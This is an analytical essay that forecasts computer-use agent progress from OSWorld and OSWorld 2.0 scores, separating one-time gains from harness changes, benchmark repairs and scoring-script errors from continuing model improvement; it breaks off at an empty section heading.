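# Forecasting the progress of computer-use agents after one-time gains run out

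## What computer-use agents are and how their scores have moved

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer to carry out tasks, through the graphical interface, the command line or both. A person states a goal in ordinary language, such as filing an expense claim or correcting a spreadsheet, and the agent pursues it using the same programs a person would. Unlike conventional automation, it doesn't need a programmer to script each job in advance or a program that offers other software a direct connection, so in principle it can work with anything that has a screen.

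Anthropic released its first model with this ability in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with an agent named Operator. Commercial systems such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, and open-source ones such as OpenClaw, now browse the web, manage files, run code and operate desktop applications for their users.

Researchers have tracked computer-use agents mainly with one test, OSWorld. When Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *OSWorld* (2024), the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%, according to the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's official results kept by Yutori, a company that builds web agents.

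### How an agent works

A typical short task in OSWorld is to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting in the Chrome browser. The agent starts with that instruction and a screenshot of a desktop with Chrome open. The model first writes out its reasoning that the option is somewhere in Chrome's settings, which it can reach through the three-dot menu in the top right corner. It then produces an action in a fixed format, such as a left click 1,890 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 95 from the top. To complete the turn, a program around the model performs the click, waits a moment, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model.

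The new screenshot shows the open menu, so the agent clicks "Settings", then "Privacy and security", and continues until the switch is on, then declares the task finished. It can also take a shorter route by typing the address of the settings page into the address bar or, if the surrounding program lets it run code, by editing the file where Chrome keeps its preferences.

The base model is the general model inside an agent, excluding the surrounding software and any training aimed at computer use. The harness is the surrounding software, which feeds the model screenshots, gives it tools, runs its actions and manages its memory of earlier turns. Changing the harness can change a score substantially. On the benchmark team's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% with a plain harness and 81.5% with a harness from the company Pointer that also let it run code.

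Grounding means finding the place on the screen where an intended action should happen. A model may correctly decide to open the three-dot menu but click a few pixels too low, on the bookmarks bar, and then every later step starts from the wrong screen.

Evaluators also set a step budget, the maximum number of turns an agent may take on one task. Yutori lists three results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that differ only in step budget: 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Some harnesses accept batched tool calls, which let an agent take several actions in one turn (such as clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter) and so do more within the same budget.

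In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Computer tasks suit RL because a script can often check the result without a human judge. Inference compute is the computation used while the agent works, as opposed to during training. It grows when the model reasons for longer or takes more turns, or when the harness runs the whole task several times and keeps the best attempt.

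### OSWorld

OSWorld contains 369 tasks, which agents carry out on a real operating system inside a virtual machine. The tasks use Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite, the GIMP image editor, the VLC media player, the Thunderbird mail client and the VS Code editor. Xie and colleagues based the tasks on real computer use and gave each one a configuration file that puts the machine into a known starting state, often partway through a job with files already open. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and sometimes fail to start when network addresses change, so the benchmark team accepts results on the remaining 361.

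Each task also has its own script that checks the final state of the machine, regardless of how the agent got there. In the Chrome example, the script would check the browser's settings to see whether "Do Not Track" is on. There is no partial credit, so a spreadsheet with nine of ten columns correct fails. An agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

People completed 72.36% of the same tasks, and this figure became the human baseline in later announcements. Xie and colleagues reported that the best model of 2024 fell short mainly in grounding and in operational knowledge, meaning familiarity with how particular programs work, such as where to find Chrome's privacy options.

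In July 2025 the team replaced the test with a repaired release, OSWorld-Verified, and began to publish results under uniform settings. To appear on the leaderboard, a developer gives the team its agent code to run or, if it is a trusted institution, shares its logs and recordings for inspection. Entries fall into three types. General models can use a computer among many other things, specialised models are trained specifically for computer use, and agentic frameworks combine one or more models in a structured workflow, commonly with one model to plan and another to locate things on the screen.

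### OSWorld 2.0

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes and an agent roughly 30 steps. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) argues that such scores overstate progress on desktop computer use, since the tasks rarely involve more than one or two applications and reward self-contained actions. The group, which also maintains the original OSWorld, built a separate test of 108 long workflows.

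The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, about 48 times as long as the median task in the original. 69.6% of the workflows take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. In one workflow, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial in a PDF, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank portal, and recover an employee detail that appears only in an earlier report. A new email changes the task while the agent is working. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask about it.

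To make such situations repeatable, XLANG Lab and collaborators host 31 websites, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat services. A simulated user answers the agent's questions using only a fixed set of information about the task. A small group of annotators produced about 90% of the workflows after studying each field through tutorials, manuals and the software itself. Only a small fraction came from interviews with practitioners. The test is closer to office work than its predecessor, but it is still not a random sample of what people do at their computers.

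Workflows have an average of 27.25 checks on their final state. Most are scripts that inspect files or records. An AI judge uses a yes-or-no checklist to assess matters such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgements account for 11.53% of the total score. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check, and the partial score is the average share of a task's checks that it passes.

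Binary completion and partial scores can differ widely. In June 2026 the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning, batched tool calls and a budget of 500 steps, reached 20.6% binary completion and a partial score of 54.8%. If every check had the same chance of success, independent of the others, the agent would need to pass about 94% of checks to finish 20.6% of tasks with 27 checks each, because 0.943²⁷ is about 0.205. The actual rate was far lower, so the successes must be concentrated in some of the tasks. On the workflows it didn't finish, the agent earned an average of (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6), or about 43% of the credit. Unfinished workflows were therefore often less than half done, and only some were one mistake away from completion.

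XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents performed individual actions well, so poor clicking explains little of their failure. The agents instead dropped constraints from the instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their budget detecting and repairing their own errors.

### The record since 2024

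The table below shows the results on both tests. The verified OSWorld scores come from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard, and most of the later OSWorld 2.0 scores come from Steel.dev, a public tracker that records who ran each test. Launch dates and test dates differ. For instance, the benchmark team tested Operator's model half a year after its release.

| Date | Test | Agent | Score | Who produced the figure |
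|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OSWorld, original release | Best model in the paper | 12.24% | Benchmark team |
| July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | OpenAI's computer-use-preview, the model behind Operator | 31.3% | Benchmark team |
| July 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Benchmark team |
| September 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Developer (Anthropic) |
| October 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Benchmark team |
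| December 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten attempts | 72.6% | Benchmark team |
| March 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.4 | 75% | Developer (OpenAI) |
| April 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Holo3, a specialised model from H Company | 80.4% | Benchmark team |
| July 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, an agentic framework | 90.2% | Benchmark team |
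| August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Benchmark team |
| June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% binary, 54.8% partial | Benchmark team |
| By autumn 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% binary, 68.3% partial | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the test |
| By autumn 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% binary, 66.9% partial | Developer (Meta) |
| By autumn 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Sai | 28.3% binary, 73.0% partial | Developer (Simular), also a co-author of the test |
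| By autumn 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | Gemini 4 Argon, best of three runs | 69.2% partial | Developer (Google) |
| By autumn 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% partial | Developer (OpenAI) |
| By autumn 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% binary, 77.9% partial | Developer (Anthropic) |

The most consistent scores in this record are for the Claude models that the benchmark team tested on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps and no extra tools. Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026, and Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August. The share of failed tasks fell from 58.6% to 14.0% in about a year. Fable belongs to a more expensive class of model than Sonnet, so some of the last increase reflects the change of class.

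The 2024 score of 12.24% fits less well at the start of the same curve because it was measured before the tasks were repaired. The first verified result above the human score of 72.36%, from Simular's Agent S3 in December 2025, came from a harness that ran each task ten times and selected the best attempt. With one attempt per task, Agent S3 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0%. A few months later OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 (Future Humanism, 2026), and in April 2026 Holo3 passed the human score by eight points without repeated attempts or the ability to run code.

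The evidence on OSWorld 2.0 is newer and more mixed. As of early September 2026, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), so most later scores come from the models' developers. Where outside measurements exist, the developers' scores are fairly close to them. Anthropic's 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5 on the older test was slightly below the benchmark team's result. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported a partial score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI measured 62.7%. Anthropic reported 55.7% for Opus 4.8, and the benchmark team measured 54.8%.

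A bigger problem is that developers have not all run the same test. The benchmark team released a second version in August 2026 with changed tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google report scores on the part of that version that works without internet access, and Anthropic says it changed both tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 may well have a real lead, but comparing its 77.9% with the other rows cannot show that.

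Comparisons within a single set-up are safer. On the offline subset, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports partial scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 (a figure the benchmark's developers reproduced) and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The launch table omits binary completion rates, which matter because the two measures can rank agents differently. In Snorkel's run, Simular's Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but a lower binary one, so it does more of the average workflow but finishes fewer workflows. The binary score matters most to someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it afterwards.

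On that measure, the best results under near-standard conditions rose from 20.6% in June to about 32% by autumn. The rise is probably real, since Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored nearly the same in tests by different organisations. Its size is less certain. Each of the 108 tasks is worth almost a percentage point, and if the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar work, each score has a standard error of about four points, before allowing for the change of release.

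Steel.dev has no OSWorld 2.0 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Results on related tests suggest that progress has continued. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real tasks of the kind clients give freelancers, Anthropic's score rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2 (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, 2026). These results can't be converted into OSWorld 2.0 scores, because both tests reward abilities that have little to do with operating a screen, such as writing code or producing a polished document.

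Many changes pushed up OSWorld scores at once between 2024 and 2026. The benchmark team repaired faulty tasks, models became accurate at clicking, and harnesses gained better memory and the ability to run code. Developers also put more computation into reinforcement learning, base models grew stronger, and agents took more turns and reasoned for longer on each task. The scores show only the combined effect of these changes, and extending their trend line assumes that whatever raised them will keep doing so. A forecaster therefore has to separate the changes and judge whether each one can raise scores again.

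## Separating one-time gains from continuing ones

A forecast of next year's score starts from today's score and adds the expected growth. One-time gains are already part of today's score and should be left out of the expected growth. Suppose an agent improved last year partly because it learned to click accurately and partly because its developers trained a stronger model. The agent will still click accurately next year, but it can't gain the same points again once it hits nearly every button it aims for.

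Splitting a year's growth into parts requires a scale on which gains add up. Percentage points are a poor choice because a five-point gain removes a tenth of an agent's failures when its success rate starts at 50%, but half of them when it starts at 90%.

### A model of test scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a better scale by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

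score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α, which differs from test to test, sets how sharply scores rise with capability. It is shallower when a test's tasks vary more in difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

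The formula doesn't use dates or computing power. Even so, the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The inverse of the logistic function converts a score p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 90% has 2.20. In log-odds the formula becomes α(C − D), so on a given test the same rise in capability always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

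As it stands, the formula credits every rise in a score to the model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores also depend on the prompt, the harness and the inference compute, and that faulty tasks put a ceiling on them. For computer-use agents, two more terms help to show where a gain came from:

log-odds of the score = α(C − D) + H + R

H is how much the harness adds relative to a reference harness, and R is how much repairs to the test add relative to its original release. This extension is illustrative, and Ho and colleagues did not fit it.

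Research on coding agents has already used a harness term. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) treated an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a harness part, and used the sum to predict results for combinations of model and harness missing from their data. An audit of OSWorld by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, supports including a repair term. The reviewers found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks and warned that correcting needlessly hard or impossible tasks makes models appear to improve.

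R is the cruder of the added terms because repairing an impossible task raises the highest reachable score instead of shifting the whole curve. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 90%, or 2.20 in log-odds.

C is also a mixture of what the base model contributes and whatever reinforcement learning (RL) added. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins, can track the base model separately. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use this loss to forecast a model's strength at that stage. The loss can't measure how much RL then adds to the model's ability to operate a computer.

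### A worked example

A hypothetical agent's score on a familiar test rises from 40% to 75% in a year. Its log-odds rise from −0.41 to 1.10, a gain of 1.50. In this example, repaired tasks and a better harness account for 0.50 of the gain, and the remaining 1.00 comes from growth in the model's capability that can continue at the same pace.

A forecaster who repeats the whole gain expects log-odds of 2.60 next year, or a score of 93%, while one who repeats only the continuing part expects 2.10, or 89%. If researchers release a harder test on which the same agent scores 20%, or log-odds of −1.39, adding the whole gain gives a forecast of 53%, and adding only the continuing part gives 41%. The table extends both forecasts to a second year, using unrounded figures.

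| Test | Score now | What the forecaster repeats | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 75% | Whole gain | 93% | 98% |
| Familiar | 75% | Continuing part only | 89% | 96% |
| Harder | 20% | Whole gain | 53% | 84% |
| Harder | 20% | Continuing part only | 41% | 65% |

On OSWorld-Verified, the more familiar test, the forecasts differ by four points after one year and by less than three after two. On OSWorld 2.0, which is harder, the difference grows from 12 points to 18. This happens because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. A small change in log-odds moves a score p by about p(1 − p) times that change, so the multiplier is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 90%. An error of 0.50 in log-odds therefore changes the score by about 12 points in the middle of the range and about four near the top, where a few faulty tasks can hide it. Someone who mistook one-time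 gains for continuing ones could look nearly right on OSWorld-Verified and still be far off on OSWorld 2.0.

The agent's 20% on the harder test already includes its one-time gains, since it uses the same accurate clicking and harness there. The correction applies only to future growth. Subtracting those gains from the starting level as well would count them twice.

The example also assumes that both tests have the same slope. If the harder one were half as steep, the same growth in capability would add only 0.50, and the forecast would fall from 41% to 29%. The slope of a new test is hard to estimate because almost no models have done well on it yet. Ho and colleagues suspect that this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests.

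### Three checks for a one-time gain

Real gains don't come labelled, but three properties help to identify those that can happen only once.

A one-time gain has a limit. Clicking can't become more than 100% accurate, and a benchmark team can't repair more tasks than are faulty. A forecaster can often estimate how much of the gain remains by sorting an agent's failures by cause. If missed clicks cause one failure in twenty, perfect clicking will remove at most about a twentieth of the failures.

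A one-time gain can't be repeated by adding more of the same input. Repairing a task that already works achieves nothing, whereas a developer can keep doubling training compute as long as money and chips allow. Some discoveries fall between these cases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares language models built on the Transformer, the design behind today's systems, with models built on an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Developers switched designs once, but the benefit grew as they added compute. The value of a harness feature could also grow if stronger models make better use of it.

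Even an input that can keep growing can produce a temporary speedup if it grows in a burst. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large jump in training compute brings future gains forward at a rate the developer can't sustain. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether the input can keep growing at the same rate, not only whether it can keep growing.

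Finally, a gain that doesn't carry over to a newly built test was probably tied to the old one. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested web-browsing agents on new tasks with human graders and found success rates far below those reported on an older test, WebVoyager. The new test may be harder, so the drop alone proves little. The paper's comparison with SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, is better evidence because old and new agents faced the same tasks. Many newer agents did no better than SeeAct. The exceptions were Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7.

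This last check works in one direction only, because a gain that carries over to other tests can still be a one-time gain. More accurate clicking, for example, helps on any test with a screen, but accuracy has a limit, so it can't produce the same growth again.

### Why the split depends on the order

Even with perfect records, a forecaster could not divide past progress among its causes in a single correct way, because the causes affect one another. For example, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents that use a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, with agents that use more elaborate ones, including OpenHands. It matched their results from the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems.

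| Model | With mini-SWE-agent | With OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% |

The score rises by 17.6 points from the weakest combination of model and harness to the strongest. Changing the harness first attributes 13.6 of those points to the harness and 4.0 to the newer model, while changing the model first attributes 5.5 to the harness and 12.1 to the model. Both splits are arithmetically correct. The discrepancy remains when the scores are converted from percentages to log-odds, where OpenHands adds 0.57 for the older model and 0.25 for the newer one.

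One of the four figures, the 52.8% reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with mini-SWE-agent, is less secure than the others because Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found that the run's task-by-task file contradicts it. But Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran the agents themselves. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, the advantage of an elaborate harness shrank from about 6 points with weaker Qwen models to 2.7 with stronger ones. The advantage doesn't always shrink as models improve, since on ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs, only the latest models consistently benefited from the elaborate harness.

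*Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in each of seven harnesses, also gives mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. The share of tasks on which an agent scored at least 0.8 varied less between harnesses for stronger models (rank correlation −0.73), but the share with full credit showed no clear sign of this (+0.16).

Because of such interactions, combining separately measured gains can overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements to language-model training one at a time. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the improvements together reduced it 7.9-fold.

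One remedy is to average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), written for banks that need to explain why two forecasts differ, recommends this average, called the Shapley value. In the SWE-bench example, it assigns 9.5 points to the harness and 8.1 to the model. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used the same method to attribute 64.9% of the improvement between two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to better algorithms and 35.1% to more compute.

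The Shapley value divides past progress fairly among its causes, but a forecaster needs to know how much the next improvement will add to today's agent. If harness gains shrink as models grow stronger, the harness's average share of past progress will overstate its future contribution.

The calculation also needs results for combinations of causes that perhaps nobody has tested. Five causes, each present or absent, make 32 combinations. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) could separate two causes of progress in small language models because they trained the combinations themselves, pairing model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. A similar study of OSWorld would have to run old models in new harnesses and new models in old ones, on both the original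 and the repaired tasks.

Leaderboards rarely contain such pairings. Across all the SWE-bench Verified runs that Bulut examined, harnesses appeared to account for 38% of the differences in ability. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness, so the data could hardly separate the harness's effect from the model's. Where models and harnesses were crossed, harnesses accounted for 14% of the differences and models for 81%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work with many more crossed pairs, the shares were 8% and 88%. These figures describe differences between agents, so they can't be used as shares of progress over time.

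Bulut's results support using a simple sum as an approximation. The sum of the model and harness parts predicted scores for combinations missing from the data to within about 4 to 7 points. The leftover effect of particular pairings had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 in log-odds, though part of that is noise and differences between software versions. Bulut's scale holds task difficulty fixed, so it isn't quite the same as the scale in the worked example, but effects of this size are still large enough to make a one-time gain of 0.50 uncertain.

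### Can one-time gains arrive in a steady stream?

Nearly every technological trend is made up of one-time improvements. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, through a long series of separate inventions. A forecaster who excluded each invention because it couldn't be repeated would have spent decades predicting stagnation. Once computer-use agents can click reliably, developers may likewise keep scores rising as before by improving memory and then error recovery.

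Evidence from general AI progress supports this objection. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 for the overall trend. So perhaps half of the growth that looks most like a continuing driver comes from discoveries that could each be made only once.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends the rule of thumb that a trend whose causes are a complete mystery should have a median expected remaining life equal to its current age. OSWorld scores have been rising since April 2024, a little over two and a half years, so the rule gives roughly a one-in-four chance that the trend will change course within the next year. But some causes of the rise are known, and a few of those are close to their ceilings, so the rule suits only the part of the growth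 that nobody can explain.

The main reply to the objection is that researchers must find each new gain, and they may not keep finding them at the old rate. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of language-model progress up to 2023, two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This estimate extrapolates from small experiments, but if it is even roughly right, progress consisted of a couple of very large improvements and many small ones.

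The rate of progress can also rise. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast based on the trend to September 2024 would have been too low, because models trained to reason at length arrived just afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to those models.

It is harder to establish how often such accelerations occur. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once. If both were responding to the same discovery, large-scale RL for reasoning, the two accelerations were a single advance that reached the companies at different times.

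Given this objection, the worked example's forecast of 41% on the harder test is cautious, because it is for a year in which nobody finds a new one-time gain. The forecast rises to 47% if new gains arrive at half the previous year's rate, 53% at the same rate, and 65% at double the rate. Repairs to an existing test can't keep producing gains, because the faulty tasks run out, but new harness methods might, since nobody knows how many useful ones remain.

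## Benchmark repair, scoring rules and the human baseline

An agent's score depends partly on how the test is maintained and run. If a travel website redesigns its pages, a scoring script that looks for a particular heading no longer finds it, and every agent fails that task until the benchmark team rewrites the script. Agents that could already do the task then pass again. A score can also change because the evaluator allows batched tool calls, leaves out part of the task set or reports the best of several runs.

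Such repairs make up the R term in the previous section's formula. They also affect the human baseline, because the people who set it worked on the unrepaired tasks.

### The July 2025 repair

According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months on more than 300 problems reported by organisations that used the test, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Simular. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before their release in April 2024.

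Many faults came from the live internet. Shopping and travel sites had begun to block automated visitors, and Speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task required. Other faults came from timing, as in a task that asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor in a document. The setup program places the cursor by pressing the down key eight times, which works only if LibreOffice Writer has finished loading.

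The most important faults for measuring progress were in scripts that rejected correct answers. When a task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, an agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone, but the script accepted only one of these. The team had also labelled a request to customise the background of VS Code as impossible because it hadn't thought of using an extension, so an agent that did the job with one would fail and an agent that gave up would pass.

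Thirty of the 369 original OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent earns the point for each by declaring it impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore have scored about 8%. In the results *OSWorld* reported in 2024, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input format scored less than that. The best score was 12.24%, only about four points higher, so these early scores are a poor base for a trend line.

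To keep scores continuous with earlier ones, XLANG Lab mostly changed the scoring scripts and edited instructions only where it saw no alternative. The new scripts accept more solutions and tolerate small differences in colour or formatting. Epoch AI, however, says the July release altered most of the instructions as well as the scripts. The accounts may differ because many of the edits were small.

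OSWorld usually scores each task as a pass or a fail, but some repaired scripts for comparing documents return a value between 0 and 1. *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings of people at work into instructions for agents, notes that OSWorld's reporting program averages these fractions with the other results and labels the average "success rate". An agent's published score can therefore be slightly higher than the share of tasks it fully completes.

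Developers had run the test on their own computers, and XLANG Lab found that scores rose and fell with the speed of the hardware. As part of the repair, the lab also moved the test to Amazon's cloud, where 50 virtual machines can run at once, and cut the running time from more than ten hours to minutes.

Running one agent on both releases would measure the effect of these changes directly. XLANG Lab reran many agents on the repaired tasks but did not publish matching scores on the old ones. The closest match is GPT-4o, which scored 5.03% from screenshots alone in 2024 and is listed at 5% in the July 2025 announcement, with no settings given. Even a proper rerun of GPT-4o would reveal little, because a better script helps only agents that can do the task, and GPT-4o could do very few. On the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, developers are asked to compare new runs with the new results. The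 curve therefore has a break in July 2025, and only indirect evidence can show how large it is.

### Faults that remained after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed the repaired test when the best agents scored almost 70% on it. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, some of which lower scores and some of which raise them. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. Another task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and its script requires noon pick-up and return times, although the instruction doesn't mention a time. The script for a third task is too lenient. The user wants to zoom out of a spreadsheet because the cells are too big, and the script accepts any reduction, even to an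 unreadable 10%.

An agent can score above 90% on a benchmark with a 10% error rate, because some faults award undeserved points and the agent may guess what an overly strict script expects. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent scored 90.2% in July 2026, so it lost less than ten points to impossible or wrongly scored tasks.

XLANG Lab changed about 10% of the instructions again between the July release and Epoch AI's review. These edits affect even the most consistent series in the record, the rise from 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5. If every edit had turned a failure into a pass, the edits would account for about 10 of the 44.6 points. Their actual contribution must be much smaller, because Sonnet 4 already passed some of the edited tasks and other edits did not change the outcome. Edits after the review may have added a little. Most of the rise therefore came from improvements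 in the agents.

Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and its script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task unsolvable. Faults like this build up between repairs and gradually lower scores. Scores then jump after the next repair, which looks like progress but is partly a recovery of points lost to these faults.

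Epoch AI's other main finding is that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the text window in which a user types commands, and that in another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python programs. One task asks the agent to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a script can do without using the spreadsheet program. This is a legitimate way to use a computer, and the next section covers how much agents gain from it. But it makes a high score weaker evidence of skill with a graphical interface than it seems. Leaderboard categories don't fully separate graphical skill from coding skill either, since Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download spreadsheet-editing packages in a harness that had no tool for running code.

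Ambiguous instructions also make scores harder to interpret. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow, because it could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on some slides the boxes are grouped. People who knew the conventions of a field, such as slide design, found its instructions less ambiguous. An agent that gets better at guessing such conventions will score higher even if it doesn't get better at operating the software.

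### How often scripts fail a successful agent

A fault in a task matters only if it changes a result. To check for this, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rejudged 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified. Two AI models judged every attempt from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the attempts: all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they agreed.

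Across the five benchmarks, 15.3% of the failures were caused by faults in the benchmark (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of failures the agent had done the task but the scoring script rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. On OSWorld, benchmark faults caused 10 of the 57 failures (17.5%). The scripts rejected eight correct solutions, and two failures came from broken tasks. Because the sample is small, the OSWorld interval is wide, at about 10% to 29%. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

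The judgements were hard to make. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of failure verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one AI judge to 20.2% for one human group. Dong and colleagues sampled only attempts that the scripts had marked as failures, so they could not tell how often scripts pass an agent that has failed.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, provide evidence on both kinds of error. To get reliable verdicts for testing their AI verifier for computer tasks, they had people judge attempts on OSWorld-Verified. The benchmark's scripts had passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 202 of the 361 tasks (55.9%). The human judges found 34 more successes and no wrong passes, which raises the score to 65.4%.

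About 21% of the agent's recorded failures were therefore successes. Correcting them adds 0.40 to the log-odds score for the same attempts. The previous section's worked example allowed 0.50 for repairs and a better harness together, so the effect of scoring errors alone can be nearly that large.

Cui and colleagues also tested a much weaker model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which the scripts passed on 22.4% of tasks. Their accuracy figures for the various verifiers imply that only about 8% to 11% of its recorded failures were scoring errors. One would expect a lower share for a weaker agent, because it fails most tasks through its own mistakes and a bad script rarely changes the outcome. As agents improve, a growing share of their remaining failures comes from tasks where the script is at fault.

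If between 17% and 21% of Claude Fable 5's failures were also scored wrongly, correct scoring would raise its 86.0% score by about two and a half to three points. The share could be higher for such a strong agent, or lower if later repairs removed the worst faults. Either way, repairs can add little more to scores on the old test. Differences of a few points between the leading agents may mostly reflect how closely each agent's work matches what the scoring scripts accept.

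### Releases, subsets and judges in OSWorld 2.0

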